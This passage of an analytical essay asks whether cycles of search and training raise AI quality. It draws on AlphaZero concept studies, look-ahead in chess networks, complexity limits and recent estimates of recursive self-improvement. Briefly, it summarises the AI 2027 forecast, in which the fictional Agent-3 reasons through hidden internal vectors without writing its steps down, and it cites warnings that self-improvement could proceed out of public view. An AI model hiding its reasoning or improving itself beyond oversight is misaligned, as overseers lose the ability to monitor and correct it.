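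### Newborn brains and copied networks

It is tempting to say that culture changes what a mind contains, while training changes the machine itself. But learning calculus also alters the connections in a student's brain, much as training alters a network's weights. The larger difference is in what the next generation inherits:

| | Human science | Machine training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the next learner starts | A newborn brain, with access to books and teachers | Often the previous network's weights |
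| Cost of another expert | Many years of education | Copying a file |
| Size of the learner | Nearly fixed | Developers can increase it |

Suppose a calculus course takes 200 hours and ten million students take one each year. Together they would spend two billion hours on it, or a million working years, and next year's students would have to do the same. A network needs to learn calculus only once, and developers can then copy it as many times as they have computers to run the copies.

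The limit in Mesoudi's model therefore need not apply to machines. A network that begins with its predecessor's weights does not have to relearn everything, and developers can build a larger one when it reaches its capacity, as DeepMind did when it doubled the depth of AlphaGo Zero's network. The larger network does, however, take more computation to train.

Starting from scratch has advantages too, as it did for Cook and colleagues' agents. A learner that keeps its predecessor's weights also keeps mistakes that a new learner might never make.

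### The graduate and the ancestor

A mathematics graduate can solve problems that someone born 10,000 years ago with equal natural ability could not have solved in a lifetime, and can ask questions for which that person had no concepts. Thinking ten times as fast would have done little to close the gap, because nobody has ever developed mathematics from counting to calculus alone.

On this view, education makes a person qualitatively more capable. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) criticises the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that people are smart and creative because of their brains' innate algorithms or raw processing power. If much of human intelligence consists of methods that people learn from one another, then learning better methods makes a person more intelligent.

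The opposite answer is that the graduate has the same kind of mind and has put more into it. A baby born 10,000 years ago and brought up today could presumably learn calculus as easily as anyone else. There is no barrier between the ancestor and the graduate like the one that keeps Bostrom's chimpanzees from learning complex language. The ancestor would also have known many things about plants and animals that the graduate does not.

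The first answer compares what the two people can do, and the second compares what they could learn. Accumulated culture has produced a difference in kind in what they can do, because the ancestor could not have caught up with the graduate by thinking for a few more years. Thousands of years of science have changed very little about what they could learn, since every child still has to begin with counting.

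## Whether compressed search is a higher quality of intelligence

Premise 5 says that what builds up over rounds of search and training is quality, and not merely stored speed. Whether it is true depends on what "higher quality" means, as it did in comparing the mathematics graduate with the ancestor. The phrase has at least three meanings:

- *Better answers:* the system gives better answers in the same time.
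- *New reach:* it finds answers that the earlier system could not have found in any feasible time.
- *New concepts:* it uses concepts that the earlier system could not form or grasp.

### What follows by definition

Amortized search by definition gives better answers in the same time, but one round of training doesn't necessarily let a system solve problems it couldn't solve before. The earlier system had already found the answers in the training set by searching. The successor may also answer new problems immediately, but the earlier system could probably have solved most of them with the same search.

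Many rounds can achieve more, because ten rounds of ten-move searches can in principle reflect play a hundred moves deep. If a game has three plausible moves at every turn, each search examines 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, lines of play. A direct hundred-move search would have to examine 3¹⁰⁰ lines, which would take about 10³¹ years at a billion lines per second.

The cycle saves work only if the network generalizes, applying what it learns from some positions to others that are alike in some way that matters. If it had to learn every position separately, it would need values for about 3⁹⁰ positions ninety moves ahead before searches nearer the start could use them.

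Claiming that a network has concepts an earlier version could not form requires separate evidence and a clear definition of "could not." AlphaGo Zero's network kept the same architecture throughout its three-day run, so the starting network could acquire every concept the final one had, given the right training. The useful question is whether the earlier network could have formed a concept without further changes to its weights. The distinction is less clear for language models, which can define a new idea in their written reasoning and then use it.

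A system can have one kind of quality without another. KataGo plays better moves than any human, yet it misjudges rings of stones that people can easily learn to judge. Language models trained on their own successes clearly give better first answers, but their base models can often reach the same answers if given many attempts.

### A fast dog, a giant table and a patient clerk

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in about five weeks. It might become very good at things dogs already do, but it seems unlikely to discover algebra.

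This is a strong argument against getting new concepts from speed alone. It is weaker against the training route, because training changes the mind that runs fast. Vinge allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind might produce a different result. But if the dog never wrote a correct line of algebra, a checker would have no success to reward, and training would have nothing to build on.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation of limited length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up each reply. Block concluded that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

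Like Block's machine, amortized search does the hard work in advance and answers quickly later. If a chess network merely stored the results of searches, Block's conclusion would apply to it too. But Block's table could not be built, because with 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained cannot have relied on such a table, since it also solved puzzles it had never seen.

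Finally, imagine a clerk who carries out a better mind's program by hand. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has 15 layers and processes all 64 squares of the board. Judging from its layer sizes, one move takes roughly four billion multiplications. At ten seconds each, without sleep or mistakes, the clerk would need about 1,200 years to choose a move.

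The move would be excellent, but the clerk wouldn't need to know why, or even that the numbers represent a game of chess. Perhaps the clerk and the paper together form a system that understands chess. Even then, the clerk would have gained no new concept, and no one could practically wait 1,200 years for an answer.

### The universality argument

The clerk illustrates a general fact about computers. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can carry out any algorithmic process. Any such computer can therefore simulate any other. If minds are computations, this may seem to imply that they differ only in speed and memory, with no separate scale of quality.

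The physicist David Deutsch has the best-known version of this argument. In an essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says he proved universality in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation, and that it had only been a guess until then. Universality is the claim that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes.

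Deutsch also holds that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. This is a stronger claim, since the clerk can run a program without understanding it. If it is true, a machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not have concepts that are permanently beyond them. A training cycle might still improve quality by turning a system that was not a universal explainer into one. After that, only the system's speed and memory could improve.

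The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch with an adult literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. The host asked whether all of them could create the theory of quantum computing. A defender of universality can answer that they lack knowledge or interest, not capacity. But unless someone says how much teaching would be enough, no failure to learn could count against the claim.

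Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory and must accept any program, whereas a brain has limited memory and nobody can wipe and reload it. A limit on the amount of memory may then also limit which ideas a person can have. If an idea makes sense only to someone who can hold a hundred interacting parts in mind at once, notes on paper may not be a substitute. Another comment there points out that people could hardly discover such a limit in themselves, because they couldn't think of the missing idea.

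The most important reply to "only speed differs" is that a better method can save more time than any fixed increase in speed. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 names takes about 500,000 comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 10,000. For a million names, the numbers are 500 billion and 20 million. The better method's advantage grows from 50-fold to 25,000-fold and keeps growing with the list, whereas a faster computer divides the time for every list by the same number.

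Universality therefore rules out very little in practice. Two systems may be able to compute the same things given unlimited time and still differ enormously in what they can find in a lifetime. Whether training produces better methods or only a store of earlier results depends on what happens inside the network.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

Nobody taught AlphaZero concepts such as king safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was growing fastest. The network could contain this information without using it, but the timing suggests that the two developments are connected.

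Self-taught networks don't always learn things in the same order as people. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours, according to Silver and colleagues, it had learned about influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. It learned ladders, which are long series of forced moves, only much later, perhaps because they are hard to judge in a fixed number of layers. Compression may work better for ideas that apply in many positions than for long calculations, even simple ones.

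Some of AlphaZero's concepts may be new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for them by comparing the line of play that the search chose with worse lines it had considered. They represented a concept as a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen line and a worse one. For example, if one feature is consistently stronger along the chosen line, v can be non-zero for that feature alone. The condition is reversed for plans that avoid something.

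Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first required that a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. The researchers trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small training set, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. The second filter, a rough measure of novelty, kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

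Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

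In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but it lured the pawn forward and weakened the opponent's king. This made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop later. Players already knew each of these ideas, but not this way of combining them.

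The experiment was small, and "solved" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learnt to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this is evidence only of ideas that people had not formed. The method is unlikely to find ideas that people could not form, because it discards any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero cannot learn from examples.

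### Looking ahead in one pass

Jenner and colleagues asked whether a chess network can look ahead to future moves without running a search. They studied a version of Leela Chess Zero's network that had learnt from an earlier model's searches, so it is a clear case of distillation. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, and they counted each player's turn as one move.

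The network keeps separate activations for each square. When the researchers took the square where the *third* move of the solution lands and replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered position, the network often gave the correct *first* move a lower probability. The average effect in one layer was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares unrelated to the solution or the alteration was much smaller.

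They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, sometimes had a large effect on the choice of move. A simple program could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from those of an untrained network.

So the network works out some of what will happen next, as well as recognising positions that resemble old ones. However, Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely, and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

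The network may look ahead and still not use what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations of each layer into a choice of move. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and 23,601 that met similar criteria but that the network solved. Most of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quieter move.

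The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles, so a failure to calculate does not explain why it got them wrong. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they altered the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

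The preference is probably useful in ordinary games, since the last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points overall. But when the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits, so training on these positions would have taught the network to favour that move. The network had learnt both a way of looking ahead and a general habit of caution, and the habit sometimes overrode the result of looking ahead.

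### Stored search or new representations

The best argument that quality is stored search is that everything AlphaZero learnt about good moves came from the rules, the results of games and its own searches. King safety matters only because of what can happen to an exposed king several moves later, and a long enough search would find this without the concept. Even the look-ahead inside Leela is a small, fast search. On this view, concepts are shortcuts for predicting what more searching would find, and training does the searching in advance.

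Researchers could test this view by freezing an early network's weights and letting it spend as much computation on a single new problem as a later version's entire training took. If it matched the later version even on the hardest problems, training would have saved time without adding anything that search could not replace. In Hex, the weaker networks' performance levelled off as their search grew, which counts somewhat against the view, but those searches examined at most 512 positions per move.

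The opposing argument is that compression adds something no single search contains. A network too small to store every search result has to learn what the results have in common. The next search can then use the network to discard thousands of bad lines at once or recognise a promising plan before it succeeds, so ten shallow searches with training in between might match one search too deep to run. An exhaustive search would eventually find the same moves, but Bostrom's patient person with a pencil would too, so finding them eventually doesn't show the same quality of intelligence.

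In games, this second account explains more of the evidence, including the student's success on unfamiliar puzzles and the concepts that appear in the network but not in its training data. It is less certain that the new representations extend what search can find. Leela's tendency toward caution reduces the search needed for puzzles that the network already solves, but Sandmann and colleagues found that the forgotten ones need more search as a result.

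A more direct test would build on the teaching experiment of Schut and colleagues. They measured how often the early version of AlphaZero chose its teacher's move after learning a concept, but not how much the concept helped its search. Researchers could give the taught version 1,000 simulations per move and an untaught copy a million, then test both on positions very different from the teaching examples. If the taught version found winning plans that the untaught copy kept missing, the concept would have given it an ability that a thousand times as much search did not.

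## What becomes of the separate ceilings

Even if a network learns only the results of earlier searches, training changes how much the next search can achieve. Speed, numbers and quality may each have a ceiling, but repeating search and training can move some of those ceilings.

### Three ceilings

Let P(w, s, n) be the performance of a system with network weights w that takes s sequential steps on each problem and runs as n copies.

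- The *speed ceiling* is the highest performance that more steps can bring, with the same weights and number of copies. A faster machine fits more steps into the same time.
- The *collective ceiling* is the highest performance that more copies can bring, with the same weights and number of steps.
- The *quality ceiling* is the highest performance that any weights could give a network of the same size and design, with the same steps and copies.

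The speed and collective ceilings depend on the current weights, so training on the results of search can raise them. The quality ceiling already assumes the best possible weights, so this training can only bring the system closer to it. Raising the quality ceiling takes a larger or better-designed network.

Suppose that a single attempt has a 10% chance of solving each of 40 problems, a 0.1% chance on each of another 30, and no chance on a final 30. Developers train the system on its successes, and the three rates rise to 90%, 10% and 0.1%. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, the average number of problems solved would be:

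| | 1 copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 43 | 70 |
| After training | 39 | 73 | 100 |

After training, 100 copies solve more problems than 10,000 did before. The collective ceiling rises from 70 to 100 only because practice on the first 70 problems also helped with the other 30. If it had not helped, the system would give much better first answers, but its collective ceiling would stay at 70.

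### A game, a proof and an experiment

In a board game, perfect play limits all three forms. Jones's best models reached it on small Hex boards, where more search could not improve their play. A network that answers without search may not reach it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites Hex data in which players reached perfect play only by searching during the game. Nobody knows how far above AlphaGo Zero's rating perfect play in Go would be.

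Formal mathematics has no such top. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether a given statement has a proof by checking every candidate up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements. Some fairly short theorems therefore have no proof short enough for any system to write down. In practice, provers stop much earlier, when they run out of statements of the right difficulty or need a concept that nobody has defined.

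Experimental science also needs information from outside. Suppose 1,000 explanations of a battery fault are equally likely, and each yes-or-no experiment takes 30 days. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, or 41 years. A better scientist might design experiments that each rule out half the remaining explanations, and finish after ten of them, or 300 days. If none of the ten experiments depended on another's result, ten laboratories could run them all at once and finish in 30 days.

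In this example, better thinking makes most of the experiments unnecessary, and copies remove most of the waiting. But reliably picking out one of 1,000 equally likely explanations still takes at least ten yes-or-no results, and a faster computer doesn't make the battery age faster.

### Problems that need many steps in a row

Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but enough processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Some calculations seem to allow no such shortcut. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state is determined by its current state and those of its two neighbours. Processors can update a whole row at once, but nobody knows a general way to skip to the millionth row.

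Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if no circuit of manageable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Rule 110 is an example if a widely held but unproven assumption is true. They argue that simulating colliding particles, some long decision problems and step-by-step mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

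A language model's network, usually a *transformer*, has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass through a transformer of limited numerical precision can compute only what circuits of constant depth can. They link this limit to the parallel design that makes such networks practical to train at large scale. In *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), Chiang extended the result to much higher precision than any practical system uses.

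For example, suppose a list records 1,000 shuffles of five cards. Combining the shuffles in pairs gives the final order in ten rounds, but a longer list needs more rounds. According to Liu and colleagues, a network with a fixed number of layers would in effect have to memorize the result of every possible list. Just ten shuffles can form 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, different lists.

A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token requires another pass through the network. A 96-layer network takes 96 layer steps to process 32,768 tokens at once, but over 3 million to write that many. Distillation can therefore shorten a model's reasoning or improve each step, but it probably can't compress every long calculation into a single pass.

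Some experiments are consistent with the theory. Liu and colleagues cite mathematics tests in which longer reasoning beat majority voting for the same number of tokens, and a simulated walking task in which doubling a network's depth helped more than making it 16 times as wide. But extra steps do not always help. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, chains of revisions did worse than independent attempts.

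The theorems concern the hardest cases of problems that can grow without limit. They don't show that typical cases are serial, or that a network with 96 layers is too shallow for the sizes people care about. An approximate answer may also be good enough. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved over 95% of its puzzles without search, although exact calculation in chess can require many steps.

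The training cycle also has a minimum serial time. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had nearly 200 rounds, and each round needed the network from the previous one. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, the games would have taken over four hours even if all the games in each round had run at once. Running more copies could not have shortened that time, although faster processors could have.

### Compact networks and the hardest searches

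Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. One example is deciding whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most n symbols, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists call this class of problems *NP*. A fast method for any one of the hardest problems in the class would give a fast method for every problem in it.

Suppose that unlimited training could produce, for each problem size n, a compact circuit that solved every instance of these problems. "Compact" means that the circuit's size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that this would imply something most experts think is false.

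If a compact circuit C could always find a y that fits x, the claim "for every x, there is a y that fits x" would be equivalent to "there is a compact circuit C such that, for every x, C(x) fits x", which puts "there is" first. Longer claims alternate between the two phrases many times, as in a chess problem, where there must be a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. Researchers believe that each extra alternation allows harder problems, and these levels of difficulty form the *polynomial hierarchy*. With compact circuits, we could keep swapping the order until every such claim needed only one "there is" followed by one "for every", and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

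If the hierarchy doesn't collapse, no amount of training can produce compact networks that solve all of these problems. The same limit applies to written reasoning if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of n, because a compact circuit can then represent the whole calculation.

The theorem doesn't show that most instances are hard, or how large n must be before a network fails. A search that takes 1.01ⁿ steps counts as infeasible in theory, but it needs only about 21,000 steps at n = 1,000. A circuit with n³⁰ parts counts as compact even though nobody could build one for n = 100. Also, mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they have reason to believe, and these may be much easier to prove than the worst cases.

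So the theory allows the cycle to raise all three kinds of performance a long way. It mainly rules out a fast network that replaces every search.

### From Go to forecasts of rapid progress

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took DeepMind's program as evidence for his side because it had become stronger with a simpler design and without using centuries of human Go knowledge. He added that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing humans, which was faster than he would have predicted and had happened without an AI redesigning itself.

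Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the many simple tools from computer science that beat people at particular tasks. He argued that work across the whole economy requires complicated combinations of tools and much detailed knowledge, so rapid progress in Go was weak evidence of how fast one system could improve at everything.

AlphaProof later applied much the same method to mathematics, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a simple method can spread to new subjects. But AlphaProof relied on accumulated human knowledge much more than AlphaGo Zero did. Neither program tests Hanson's claim about the economy as a whole.

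In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the argument to language models. He writes that heavy use of inference compute during training could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement. The version on the website of the research organisation Forethought suggests starting the cycle with a model such as GPT-4o. Each round might take much less time than the usual gap between large new models.

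Ord says this might fail. The cycle could level off early, need much larger networks at each step, or take years of engineering. He treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. He also warns that a company could advance many steps without the public knowing, because it would not have to release the intermediate models.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a story, describes a future in which the cycle works. By early 2027, its fictional company OpenBrain has models that can judge work with no definite right answer. It trains Agent-3 on the best results produced through long reasoning, tool use and many cooperating copies. Agent-3 also passes thousands of numbers from its later layers back to its earlier ones, where an ordinary model passes only a token carrying about 17 bits. This lets it reason through many serial steps without writing them down.

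In the forecast, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. They make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is no longer the main constraint. The forecast thus assumes a very high collective ceiling for programming and a much lower one for research. A July 2025 update pushed back the median date for such an AI programmer by a year and a half.

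The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that models can judge subjective work well enough. The forecast says that self-improvement had already had minor successes in general intelligence and links to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but that paper covered five algorithmic tasks with known answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 is more relevant evidence, but its grader judged proofs and ran without human grading for only two rounds.

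### How strong the feedback is now

The most careful recent estimate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and covers AI research as a whole. The paper asks under what conditions progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Its model includes Bostrom's research route, in which a system finds better algorithms, so it does not directly test search and distillation. But training data that models produce can also count as progress in algorithms.

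The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a given capability requires. If efficiency doubles, developers need half as much compute. Progress then keeps accelerating if

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

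The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because, by the estimates they use, both have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

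Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the survey overstates the gain. They conclude that progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the feedback is getting stronger.

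The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold in its formula to about 7%, and the survey figure would exceed that. If research effort were growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 31%. Research effort may well be growing faster than the paper assumes, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

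Feedback below the threshold still speeds up efficiency growth. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency would add about 0.56% to research effort. If the outside inputs to research kept growing steadily and training compute stayed fixed, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)). If those inputs stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

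Other evidence points to stronger feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, so it is only an indirect measure of how much they discover with them.

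### Height, pace and cost

A cycle with strong feedback can still have a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further rise in A adds nothing until developers use more compute. Real algorithms need not follow this formula, but there is evidence that many past improvements worked best at large scale.

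Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the research. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and its overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both parts start at 10, overall efficiency is 5. If AI then improves only A₂, overall efficiency can never exceed 10, however large A₂ becomes. Cunningham and colleagues expect these short bursts of progress to come first in work that is easy to check. They warn that models could improve quickly at optimizing code without getting much better at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

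Running the cycle faster brings improvements sooner but doesn't raise the final level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of feedback, the growing difficulty of further improvements, and the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. For example, ten rounds that each raise performance by 20% multiply it by about 6.2, whether they take ten months or ten years.

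Each round may also take a lot of compute. Ord roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 is trained on 10 trillion tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer. If amplification made each answer 1,000 times as long, 10 million training answers would total 10 trillion tokens. By his approximation, producing them would take about as much compute as the original training, not counting distillation. Ten such rounds would take ten times as much, unless the developers could train the model on fewer or shorter answers.

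Costs may rise further as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest. The research group METR has estimated the cost of some harder improvements, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a version that people had already optimized heavily, and the models made only small contributions.
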